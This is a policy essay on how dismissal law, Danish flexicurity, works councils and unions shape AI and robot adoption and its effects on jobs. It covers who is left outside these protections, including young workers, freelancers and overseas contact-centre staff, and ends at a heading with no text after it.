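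Management also matters within countries. Bick and colleagues asked workers whether their employer rewards good performance, promotes people for it and acts when someone consistently does badly. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use AI.

These results leave less of the variation in adoption for dismissal law to explain, but they don't rule out an effect. An employer that can't easily dismiss people will probably score worse on the question about poor performance. Strict law could also discourage firms from growing, and small firms use less AI. In both cases, part of the effect measured for management or firm size would come from the law.

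Cette and colleagues still find a link with dismissal law after including management skills and computer training in their estimates. But those two factors are more clearly linked to adoption than the law is, since they are also associated with fewer firms using no AI at all. A government that wants more AI could therefore start with training, which doesn't require weakening job protection.

### Why slower adoption may not save jobs

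*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would overstate its benefits. To address this, the paper predicts each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. It finds that AI raised output per worker by 4% on average, that employment didn't fall in the short run, and that wages were higher at firms that adopted AI.

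If that is typical, a law that delays AI adoption by a year saves no jobs on average at these firms, and their staff wait a year longer for higher pay. But the average can hide job losses, because a company that dismisses 30 people in customer service and hires 30 in sales shows no change in employment. The result is also weak evidence about later years, when companies have had time to reorganise around AI.

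Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries in Europe or the United States. But Mammadov (2026), in *Automation and Jobs*, found that more robots went with fewer routine jobs across 32 European countries from 1994 to 2019. Slower adoption of robots may therefore have preserved some of those jobs, at least for a time.

Job losses depend on how many firms adopt AI and how many staff each of them cuts. Suppose 30% of firms in a country with loose laws adopt AI, and each cuts 2% of its staff. In a country with strict laws, only 20% adopt it, but each cuts 5%, because AI is worthwhile only if the savings cover the severance. If all firms are the same size, the first country loses 0.6% of its jobs and the second loses 1%. Alternatively, a strict law might not slow adoption but lead firms to retrain people they would otherwise have dismissed.

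To find out, researchers would have to follow workers at firms that adopt AI under different dismissal laws. None of these studies does that.

Researchers also disagree about how strict dismissal laws affect total employment. TUAC cites research in which strict laws reduce hiring and job losses by similar amounts, so total employment hardly changes. A newer study of firms in OECD countries, summarised in the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), found that strict laws make employment steadier when sales rise and fall, but also reduce it. If so, the laws that make existing jobs more secure also leave fewer jobs for people who are out of work.

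### Denmark

Danish employers can dismiss workers relatively easily, but unemployed people get generous benefits and extensive help with training and finding work. Economists call this combination "flexicurity". In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42% of Danish firms used AI, the highest share in the EU and about twice the average of 20%.

*Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) estimates what large listed companies pay when they cut jobs, using about 250 restructuring plans. The cost per dismissed employee was about 31 months' salary in Germany, seven in the United States and two to three in Denmark. At those rates, dismissing 30 people who each earn €40,000 a year would cost €3.1 million in Germany and €200,000 to €300,000 in Denmark. If AI replaced them at no further cost, the saved salaries would cover the dismissals after 31 months in Germany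 and two to three months in Denmark.

The German figure is probably higher than what most employers pay. It comes from companies that dismissed at least 100 people at once and often offered generous packages. The chip maker Infineon, for example, set aside €280,000 for each of 500 jobs, or about 50 months' average pay. By contrast, the German call centre in the earlier example paid an average of five months' salary under its social plan. Companies also have a reason to overstate restructuring costs slightly, because doing so makes their ordinary business look more profitable.

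Denmark fits the theory that firms adopt more AI where dismissal is cheap, but Sweden and Belgium fit it less well. Bick and colleagues report that more than 35% of firms in Sweden and Finland also used AI, though restructuring costs more in Sweden than in Denmark. Belgium has some of Europe's strictest rules on collective redundancies, yet it is one of the four countries where Cette and colleagues found that over 20% of firms used at least three kinds of AI.

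Estimates of the Dutch adoption rate depend heavily on the survey. Canton's figure is 13%, which would fit the idea that strict dismissal law has slowed adoption. But in Eurostat's survey, which leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, the rate is about 34%, close to what Bick and colleagues project for the United States.

### Protecting incomes instead of jobs

Canton argues that Denmark's system protects the person instead of a particular job. It shifts some of the risk of technological change from employers to society, so employers can reorganise sooner. Displaced workers get an income and help finding new work, whether they lost their jobs because of AI, the loss of a customer or their employer's bankruptcy. This protection also makes more sense than severance if a job will disappear within a year or two anyway.

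Coatanlem and Coste would apply the Danish approach only to high earners. They argue that technology companies need to be able to abandon failed projects cheaply, and that lower-paid workers could keep their present protection. Science|Business reports that Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, has publicly supported their findings, but they also thank him as a donor to the organisations that made the research possible.

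The proposal looks riskier now than it did when the main worry was failed research projects. Programmers, lawyers and analysts are often high earners, and generative AI can do a growing share of their work, so the proposal would remove their protection just as they began to need it. They usually have more savings than a call-centre worker, but unemployment benefits are often capped, so they replace a smaller share of a high salary.

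TUAC objects to weaker job protection more generally because it reduces workers' bargaining power, even if they never lose their jobs. It cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which made dismissal easier at firms with more than 15 employees. Productivity at those firms rose by an average of 1% a year over the next five years, but the share of income that went to workers fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC concludes that employers took the gains. However, the rise in productivity weakens TUAC's argument that looser rules don't raise it. TUAC adds that secure jobs make it easier for people to start a family or invest in skills, and that unemployment benefits can only partly replace this security.

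Another objection is that when a Danish company replaces its staff with AI, it keeps the savings while taxpayers and members of unemployment insurance funds bear more of the cost. Under a German social plan, the company pays part of the workers' losses. A government could recover some of the cost through taxes, but it would have to design them so they didn't discourage the adoption it had just made easier.

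The order of reforms also matters, because a parliament can relax dismissal law in a single vote, while good training programmes take years to build and need money every year. Countries that copied Denmark's loose dismissal rules without its training programmes would leave displaced workers worse off. The EU could do little to fill the gap, because its member states control most employment and training policy. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Can Europe's social model survive AI?*, the EU's fund for displaced workers has €35 million for 2026–27. At €10,000 a person, that would pay to retrain 3,500 people.

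## Do works councils and unions protect jobs when firms automate?

In German factories that bought their first robots, production workers were more likely to keep their jobs if the plant had a works council. But the plants with councils also hired fewer new people, so the councils seem to have affected who had the jobs more than the number of jobs. Nobody has yet run a comparable test for AI.

### Following workers when the robots arrive

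Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, studied German plants that first adopted robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked an annual survey of about 15,000 workplaces to social security records, which track workers' jobs and earnings even after they leave a plant. They looked at production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at the plant for at least two years before the robots came, so the sample excludes anyone hired to run them.

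Plants with a works council tend to be larger, more productive and better paying, so comparing them directly with other plants would be misleading. Findeisen and colleagues therefore paired each worker at a robot-adopting plant with one at a plant that never adopted robots. The paired workers were in the same industry and broad occupation, had similar pay and experience, and worked at plants of similar size. Either both plants had a council or neither did. The sample has 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

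The council's effect is then

(A₁ − N₁) − (A₀ − N₀)

where A is the change in an outcome, such as the share of workers still at the plant, for workers whose plant adopted robots. N is the change for their counterparts at plants without robots, and 1 and 0 stand for plants with and without a council. The first bracket is the effect of robots where there is a council, and the second is their effect where there isn't one.

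This removes any lasting difference between plants with and without councils, but not every source of error. If plants with councils tended to buy robots to expand, while others bought them to cut costs, the estimated effect of councils would wrongly include that difference. Findeisen and colleagues partly checked for this by allowing for plant size and for investment in buildings or computers at the same time. Workers at plants with councils were still more likely to stay, but with the investments included, the effect took longer to appear and the estimate was less precise.

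The study also rests on fewer plants than the number of workers suggests. The survey found only 215 plants that had newly adopted robots, and about 92 of them had a works council. Findeisen and colleagues calculated their margins of error by pairs of workers, although robot adoption and council status vary only between plants, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

### Who kept their jobs and pay

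About 12% of the production workers left their plant within three years. At plants with a works council, workers were about 4 percentage points more likely to stay if the plant had adopted robots than if it had not. At plants without a council, adopting robots made no clear difference on average to whether workers stayed.

Robot adoption was associated with greater job security, possibly because plants that adopt robots often grow. Findeisen and colleagues think a works council helps current staff get part of the gain through safer jobs.

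*Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, another study of German factories, finds that robots didn't reduce employment in any occupation or age group, but that turnover among low-skilled workers rose sharply. In such factories, a works council mostly protects individual workers from being replaced by other workers. ZEW, Schlenker's research institute, goes further than the evidence in its press release *Technologisation*, where it claims that robots often bring job cuts and that works councils prevent them.

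Losing a job does less harm if another one is easy to find, so Findeisen and colleagues also counted people who had moved to a different employer. Workers whose plant adopted robots were up to 1 percentage point less likely to have any job three years later if the plant had no works council, but there was no such loss at plants with one.

Workers aged 55 to 60 gained the most. A works council raised their chance of being employed anywhere by about 2 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 2.5% of the group were out of work. Councils kept older workers at the plant no more often than younger ones, but younger workers who left usually found another job, so a council made less difference to whether they were employed.

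Councils had no effect on the average wage, but for workers in simple, routine manual jobs, pay was about 3.5% higher relative to similar workers without a council, or about €105 a month for someone earning €3,000. The gap arose because plants without a council cut these workers' pay, not because plants with one raised it. A council can't bargain over wages directly, but it has a say in which pay grade a worker belongs to, so it can resist a demotion. The result for older workers is in the same direction but less precise. Both wage results cover only people who stayed at the plant, so they leave out anyone who had to take a worse-paid job elsewhere.

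The effect of works councils on retention also depended on how easily a plant could find new staff. Findeisen and colleagues measured this by comparing vacancies with job seekers in each plant's occupations and region. Councils made a clear difference in the quarter of plants where workers were easiest to find. Where workers were scarce, plants kept similar shares of their staff with or without a council, presumably because anyone who left would have been hard to replace.

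### Better robots and faster productivity growth

German employers complain that works councils slow down change. Findeisen and colleagues found no significant difference in robot adoption between similar plants with and without a council, but their estimate is too imprecise to settle the question. They estimated that a council made adoption 0.4 percentage points less likely, with the usual margin of error running from 1.2 points less likely to 0.4 points more likely. Only 1.6% of plants in the sample were new adopters, so councils may have had no effect or may have prevented a large share of robot purchases.

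Among the plants that did adopt robots, those with a council had about as many robots per worker. But the share of large, powerful robots that work behind a safety fence was 17 points higher. The plants also differed in other ways, after allowing for size, industry, age and the share of highly qualified staff:

| Plants with a council, compared with other adopters | Two to four years before | Around adoption | Up to two years after |
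|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher* | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher* |
| New hires in the first half of the year | 3 fewer | 7 fewer* | 4 fewer |

\* Statistically significant difference.

Findeisen and colleagues explain the faster productivity growth partly by the cost of displacing workers. An employer that expects to negotiate with a council over every worker it displaces has less reason to invest in so-so automation, so the projects it still goes ahead with should be better ones. Schlenker also told ZEW that councils help ensure that a plant chooses suitable robots and trains people to use them. Workers may be more willing to learn skills that are useful only at their own plant if they expect to stay there.

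If the first explanation is right and councils discourage poor projects, plants with councils should buy robots less often. The study didn't detect this, but its margin of error is wide, so it may have missed a real difference. The explanation based on training doesn't imply fewer purchases, since a council can improve how a plant uses its robots without discouraging it from buying them.

Better management could also explain much of the pattern in the table. Companies that cooperate well with their councils might plan carefully and train their staff anyway. Findeisen and colleagues acknowledge that these plant comparisons don't identify causes. The estimate of the productivity gap before adoption is also so imprecise that the gap could already have been 30%, in which case it didn't grow.

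### Who bears the cost

Around the time they adopted robots, plants with a works council hired about seven fewer people in half a year than other adopters, when the average was 14 hires. They also kept more of their existing workers, and total employment didn't clearly differ between the two groups. So at least some of the jobs that the councils protected would otherwise have gone to new hires.

*Unions and Automation Risk*, which follows workplaces over time, reports a similar pattern for unions. Automation can lead to more hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but this extra hiring disappeared in unionized workplaces, probably because unions have an incentive to put current members first when automation threatens their work.

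Non-production workers also bore some of the cost. In a later summary of their research, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils limited these workers' earnings gains when plants introduced robots. This kept inequality within the plant from rising, which many production workers would welcome but an engineer or a sales manager might not.

### Regions, boardrooms and the rest of Europe

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth et al., 2021) examines the effects of robots across German regions, using robot data for 1994 to 2014. According to a summary by Findeisen and colleagues, robots reduced employment mainly in regions with few union members, and workers were more likely to stay with their employer where unions were stronger.

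In Germany, protecting jobs from automation may have meant lower pay. Böckler Impuls (2017), a magazine of the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, summarised early results of research on robots and employment. Germany lost industrial jobs to robots but gained as many in services, and the researchers credited unions with preserving industrial jobs. But unions had little room to win higher wages for less qualified workers, and a large share of employees earned less because of automation. A union that bargains for a whole industry may accept slower pay growth to keep people employed, while a plant's works council can stop the employer from moving a particular worker to a lower grade.

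The regional study provides stronger evidence about the effect of robots than about the effect of unions. Regions differ in how many robots they get largely because they have different industries, and researchers can use robot trends in those industries to estimate the effect of robots. They have no similar way to isolate the effect of union membership, since a region with many union members may also have large, profitable carmakers that would have kept their workers anyway. Two of the regional study's four authors, Dauth and Findeisen, also wrote the newer study of works councils, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

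Jäger, Schoefer and Heining's *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) has the strongest design of these studies. Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. The government then abruptly dropped this rule for new companies with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for older ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the change were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them probably come from the board seats. The companies with employees on the board invested more than those without.

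This is good evidence against the fear that giving employees power deters investment. But a few board seats are different from a works council with a right to consent, and the study covers all kinds of capital, not just robots. Having more machinery per worker also doesn't mean that workers are better protected.

*Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2022) covers more than 20,000 European workplaces. Those with employee representatives used more advanced technology, trained workers more and changed their production processes more often, with no sign of job losses. An earlier version of the paper suggests that representatives influence training, job design and working hours in ways that make new machines more useful.

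The survey data come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether employee representation or modern technology came first. Representatives might make it easier to introduce technology, or workers might be more likely to elect representatives in large, modern workplaces. The survey also leaves out workplaces that had already closed after automating badly. Still, the results make it hard to argue that representation and modern technology are incompatible.

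### What researchers know about AI so far

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* project, which studies German works councils, describes the role of worker representation in AI adoption as "largely unstudied". The project will combine company records with new employer surveys, but it runs until September 2028. For now, most of the evidence comes from asking managers and council members what has happened.

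*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports on surveys of 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all with at least 50 employees and a works council. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%. About two-thirds of managers saw no effect on employment, and about one-third saw a slight decrease. Council members largely agreed.

In 2025, Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also asked managers who had seen productivity gains what they did with them. Companies could give several answers:

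| Use of the productivity gains from AI | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More challenging jobs | 68% |
| Less intense work | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack are right that higher productivity doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. They stress that only a minority of companies cut staff, but 40% is a large minority for such an early stage. Less overtime can also lower pay for people who relied on it.

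A second survey had more optimistic results. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) draws on interviews with councils at about 3,700 workplaces in 2023 and again in 2025, and found a slight overall increase in jobs after AI was introduced. At private workplaces that had introduced AI, 5.5% of councils expected it to cut jobs and 12.5% expected it to create some (Böckler Impuls, 2026).

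The gap between a third and 5.5% is probably partly due to the choice of companies. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack focused on larger companies in industries where AI is especially useful. In the other survey, only about a tenth of private workplaces had introduced AI during the period. Both surveys took place before today's AI agents were available. Council members also can't always tell whether an unfilled post is related to AI.

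Neither survey can show that councils saved jobs, because both covered only workplaces with councils. Pusch and colleagues suspect that AI affects jobs differently in these workplaces, and point to the extensive employee training there. But they leave open whether their results apply to the rest of the economy. It is equally possible that AI had replaced few people anywhere in Germany by 2025.

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack's data could support a better test, because companies differ greatly in how much they involve their works councils. In 2025, 53% of councils took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% were consulted during planning. About half reported no real involvement. If councils protect jobs, companies that involve them should cut fewer jobs than similar companies that don't, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

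Many councils also make little use of their rights. Only 17% had used the right to bring in an outside expert on AI at the company's expense, and 51% had done nothing to build their own knowledge of AI. Disputes over what counts as AI are becoming more common. However, the number of companies with an agreement specifically on AI rose from four to 31 in a year. Some of the increase comes from surveying different companies, but among the 160 companies that took part in both surveys, the number rose from two to 12.

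There is less evidence on unions and AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a European study in which 20% of service-sector unions reported a collective agreement that deals with AI, and 42% were in related talks. These figures don't show how many jobs the agreements saved.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared US employment in jobs that AI could affect and in other jobs, for younger and older workers. Young workers' relative employment in the exposed jobs fell, and the decline was about 6 percentage points larger where union membership was above the median. This would fit the German pattern if unions protect experienced members and employers respond by hiring fewer beginners.

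This result is uncertain because Meng and Chen chose the comparison after seeing their main results and don't know which employers used AI. They also found practically no difference between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which let employees refuse to pay union fees and tend to weaken unions. If strong unions were the cause, there would probably be some difference.

### From factory robots to office AI

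The results on factory robots apply only partly to AI in offices. Councils will probably still favor current staff over new recruits, since only employees elect them. They may even have more influence over office AI than over robots, because employers need their consent to use software that can monitor staff, which includes many AI systems.

A bigger problem is that AI could replace more workers at once than the robots did. By 2018 the new robot adopters had an average of 3.5 robots each. A council can often find other work for the handful of people they replace, especially if the plant is growing. If an AI agent takes over the work of a 40-person customer-service team, the company may not have 40 other jobs to offer, even if it retrains the staff.

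A shortage of workers may also protect people less when an AI agent can do their job. Factories kept their staff in tight labour markets because replacements were hard to find. An employer that replaces someone with an AI agent doesn't need to recruit anyone. The shortage would still help the displaced employee find work elsewhere, unless other employers were automating the same job.

Works councils made up of office staff, at an insurance company for example, may also be less effective than councils of factory workers at a car-parts plant. The University of Bonn's *Works councils* (2025) reports research finding that blue-collar council members represent employees' interests more effectively than white-collar members do.

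Office workers have one source of bargaining power that factory workers may lack. *KI braucht Mitsprache* (Böckler Impuls, 2025) describes research on office work which finds that AI systems work well only if employees contribute their expertise, for example by preparing data and helping to train the system. Employees are willing to do this only if they have reliable guarantees, such as an agreement that they won't lose their own jobs as a result. This gives employers a practical reason to sign such an agreement, but the reason gets weaker as AI systems need less help from the people whose work they take over.

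The falling cost of AI is the main reason to doubt that councils will protect office jobs as well as they protected factory jobs. A factory buys a robot, trains people to work with it and uses it for years, so one round of talks can settle most of the consequences. Findeisen and colleagues followed workers for three years after such a purchase. An AI agent can become much cheaper and take on new tasks within one year. Suppose a council agrees that 20 employees will stay on to check an agent's replies, and the next version makes so few mistakes that five are enough. Unless the agreement protects those jobs for a fixed period, the council has to start again, and the employer has more to gain from refusing.

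## Who is left outside these protections?

Most of these protections help people who already have a permanent job with a large employer. About 93% of private-sector employees in the United States have no union contract. In Germany, 63% of workers at private workplaces with at least five employees have no works council. Job seekers, freelancers and the staff of foreign suppliers usually have even less protection, because a company can stop giving them work without dismissing anyone.

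### How many workers have a union or a works council

In 2025, 5.9% of US private-sector employees belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Including non-members covered by union contracts, the share was about 6.8%. Membership is lowest in some of the office work that generative AI can do: 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. It is also lower among people aged 16 to 24 (4.7%) than among those aged 45 to 54 (12.6%). EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025* reports growth in both the private and public sectors, but coverage across the whole economy rose only from 11.1% to 11.2%. Many of these contracts have no AI clause, so the share of workers covered by one is even smaller.

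German works councils cover far more people, but their reach is shrinking. Hohendanner and Kohaut (2025), in *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung*, report that 37% of workers at private workplaces with at least five employees had a council in 2024, down from 41% in 2015 and 49% in 1996. Only 7% of these workplaces have one, because councils are much more common at large employers. The shares by size include the public sector:

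| Employees at the workplace | Share of workers with a council, 2024 |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | 2% |
| 10–20 | 7% |
| 21–50 | 16% |
| 51–100 | 32% |
| 101–200 | 50% |
| More than 200 | 84% |

An insurance clerk in Germany is much better protected than one in the United States, since 69% of German workers in finance and insurance have a works council. In information and communication, which includes most software companies, only 38% have one, and 61% have neither a works council nor a collective agreement. Across the German economy, 42% of workers have neither. Collective agreement coverage has at least stopped falling. INSM's *Tarifbindung 2025 unverändert bei 49 Prozent* cites official figures showing that 49% of employees worked for an employer with a collective agreement in 2025, the same as in previous years.

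These figures leave out many people with less secure work. The US union figures exclude the self-employed. In a July 2023 government survey, 7.4% of American workers were independent contractors in their main job. Roughly one employee in eight in Germany, and one in six in France and Spain, has a temporary contract. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that 28 million people in the EU did some work through digital platforms. In China, the official union federation counted 84 million people, about a fifth of all employees, in delivery, ride-hailing and similar work in a survey published in 2023.

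Temporary employees can lose their jobs with little protection even if they have a works council. The EU directive on collective redundancies doesn't normally count fixed-term contracts that run out, so an employer could let 30 of them end in the same month without having to consult under that directive.

### People not yet hired

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. The paper ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about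 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The estimated relative fall was 13% in the first version of the research, in August 2025, and 16% in a later version. Those estimates were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%. By the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points over the next 11 months.

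Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%, because jobs in less exposed occupations grew. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, while young workers left their jobs at a lower rate than before. Layoff notice, limits on dismissal and severance would not have helped the people employers didn't hire.

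It is much less clear that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and employers may have wanted fewer young graduates for other reasons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. It shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for education, and to 8 points, no longer statistically significant, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. But if AI takes over graduate work first, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same three economists, adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

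The decline in AI-exposed jobs may also have begun before ChatGPT, which makes it harder to attribute to AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and other occupations were already on different paths during the pandemic. Higher interest rates may explain part of the later decline. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) cites work by Tucker, who found a 12.4% fall among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

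Meng and Chen compared the recent decline in young people's employment with the declines after earlier recessions. Relative to older workers and less exposed industries, young people's employment in exposed industries has fallen by about 16%. By the same measure, it fell by about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Generative AI can't have caused those earlier declines. But older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those years, which doesn't seem to have happened this time.

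Danish research can test AI's role more directly because it identifies which workplaces use chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, with no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Young Danes have lost ground in exposed jobs too, but no more so at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at others. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites this as evidence that AI adoption isn't the main cause of the Danish decline.

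Unemployment figures don't show a crisis among new graduates either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the United States in the summer of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* describes research with data going back to 2015 that found effects on young people too small to be statistically significant. Unemployment figures can miss part of the problem, though, because a graduate who can't get a job at a bank and works in a café instead counts as employed. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

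Young Americans have probably found it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI, but the evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker.

### Freelancers and contractors

Freelancers were among the first to lose work to generative AI. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on online freelance markets and found that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, had fallen by 20–50%. Demand for AI-related work rose, but a translator can't necessarily do that work. Beginners also fared worse in work where AI helps people rather than replacing them.

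A company can cut freelancers' work within days of a new AI model's release. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, ended its work with about 10% of its contractors around the end of 2023, partly because AI could produce and translate more of its content. Because the contractors were not employees, the WARN Act did not require Duolingo to give notice of a layoff.

Freelancers in poorer countries can be in an even weaker position. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported stiffer competition, and those who had learned to use AI well were less worried about losing work. AI can also save time on unpaid tasks such as finding clients, which partly makes up for lower pay. But someone whose orders stop coming gets no notice or severance. The survey is small and covers only people still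 freelancing, so it can't show how many had already given up.

American freelancers can't easily copy the Hollywood unions. Film writers have a legal right to bargain together because the studios employ them. US labour law doesn't give independent contractors this right, and they may break competition law if they agree on minimum prices. In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people who work alone bargain collectively without breaking EU competition law, but the guidelines don't oblige clients to negotiate.

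### Workers abroad

Many companies in rich countries pay foreign suppliers to answer their customers' calls. If AI takes over those calls, people in another country lose the work.

In the Philippines, the industry kept growing after ChatGPT appeared. Contact centres and other outsourcing firms there employed about 1.8 million people in 2024.

That growth doesn't show that call-centre work is safe from AI. The total includes accounting and other office services. As AI reduces the number of calls that people answer, companies in rich countries may also be sending more of the remaining ones to Manila. If companies are first moving calls abroad and then automating them, Filipino workers would lose their jobs later than American ones, so growth up to 2024 is weak evidence of what will happen in 2028.

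Philippine law protects these workers to some extent. It allows dismissals due to labour-saving devices but requires a month's notice and at least a month's pay for each year of service. The supplier owes the notice and pay, not the foreign client that decides to use AI. If a US insurer cancels a contract for 300 agents in Manila, it doesn't have to consult them, and the WARN Act doesn't cover workplaces abroad. The insurer could still have to pay a fee for ending the contract early, which the supplier might be able to use for severance.

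### How employers can cut jobs without triggering a rule

Companies can do this in at least five ways, besides letting temporary contracts run out. The cases below show how each works, but they don't prove that any of these companies chose a method to avoid a rule.

US layoff law doesn't cover attrition, in which an employer shrinks by not replacing people who leave, though EU law may still require consultation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, largely stopped hiring in 2023 and said AI let it manage with fewer people. It shrank from about 5,500 employees at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly through attrition. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered.

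The WARN Act doesn't count voluntary departures. In January 2025, for example, Google offered severance to US staff in its Android and Pixel division who chose to leave. European employers have less freedom to use such offers, because exits they arrange can count towards a collective redundancy.

Workers can miss out on protection when dismissals stay below a legal threshold. When the British retailers Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed, about 4,400 people got no compensation for not being consulted because they worked in shops with fewer than 20 employees. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Britain could count redundancies at each shop separately. AI could make this gap more important, because a chain that introduces an AI scheduling and ordering system could remove one assistant manager from each of 500 shops without reaching 20 dismissals at any of them.

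**Outsourcing.** In 2025 GlobalLogic, a supplier to Google, dismissed more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI products. Some believed they had been training a system to do the rating. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for the raters' employment. The supplier must still follow the law on dismissal, but the workers can't bargain with the client that decides how much work there is.

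Employers can get around AI disclosure rules by giving a general reason for layoffs, though the ordinary law on dismissal and consultation still applies. In June 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that AI would reduce the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, he said the reason was culture, not AI or money. He may well have been right, but outsiders can't check. Employers' freedom to choose which reason they give may also help explain why they never cited AI in New York's layoff notices.

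A company can combine these methods. The customer-service company with 200 employees could end its agency contract, pay ten employees to leave, and not refill eight other posts that become vacant over the following year. It would have cut 18 of its own posts and the whole evening team without dismissing any employees.

### Do the protections come at young people's expense?

An employer that can't easily dismiss its staff may cut jobs by hiring fewer beginners instead. Economists call current staff insiders and job seekers outsiders. The German plants where works councils kept workers in their jobs when robots arrived, for example, also hired fewer people. In the simulation that banned dismissals, people still lost openings to AI.

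Newer evidence comes from Sweden, where the law generally makes employers dismiss the most recently hired first, so it is hard to replace older staff with younger ones. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, compared jobs within the same employers. By early 2025, employment in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% for workers aged 22 to 25 and risen by 1.3% for workers over 50, relative to other occupations. Most of the fall among younger workers came from reduced hiring; the change in departures was about a quarter as large. Lodefalk and colleagues say dismissal law could explain part of the difference between age groups.

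Strict dismissal law probably isn't the main reason employers have adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. American employers can dismiss almost anyone at will and seldom face a union in office work, yet they have adjusted in the same way. Finland also restricts dismissal, but researchers there found no decline comparable to Sweden's. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their Swedish data to match Finland's mix of jobs and industries, and the decline barely changed. Strict law may still make things worse for outsiders. Klein Teeselink and Carey found in 2026 that exposure to AI reduced job advertisements across 39 countries, and more so where employment protection was stricter.

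An example separates the effect of AI on hiring from the effect of the protection. Suppose a team of 40 normally hires six people a year to replace the 15% who leave. An AI agent then reduces the work to ten posts. If the employer dismisses 30 people, the remaining team needs only 1.5 new people a year. If the law bars all dismissals, the employer hires nobody until the team has shrunk to ten, which takes about eight and a half years.

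AI therefore removes 4.5 of the six yearly openings, and the ban removes the other 1.5. Over the whole period, outsiders lose about 13 openings because of the ban, while the 30 people who would have been dismissed gain about 140 years of employment in total. The employer has to pay for those years, which could make it less willing to expand. But the dismissals wouldn't help outsiders much either, because they would then compete with 30 experienced people for the same kind of work.

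Extra time before a job loss also helps some workers more than others. In the German factories that Findeisen and colleagues studied, older workers who lost their jobs had more trouble finding another than younger ones did. Keeping a 58-year-old employed until retirement may prevent a loss that a younger colleague would soon recover from. With a few years' warning, a 45-year-old could retrain while still earning a salary.

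This is a good reason to give current staff time, but a weaker reason to protect their jobs indefinitely. The young German workers already had experience, whereas a graduate who can't get a first job has none to offer employers. Lodefalk and colleagues warn that fewer entry-level jobs now could mean fewer experienced specialists later. They add that recent graduates often haven't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance.

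### Measures that could reach more people

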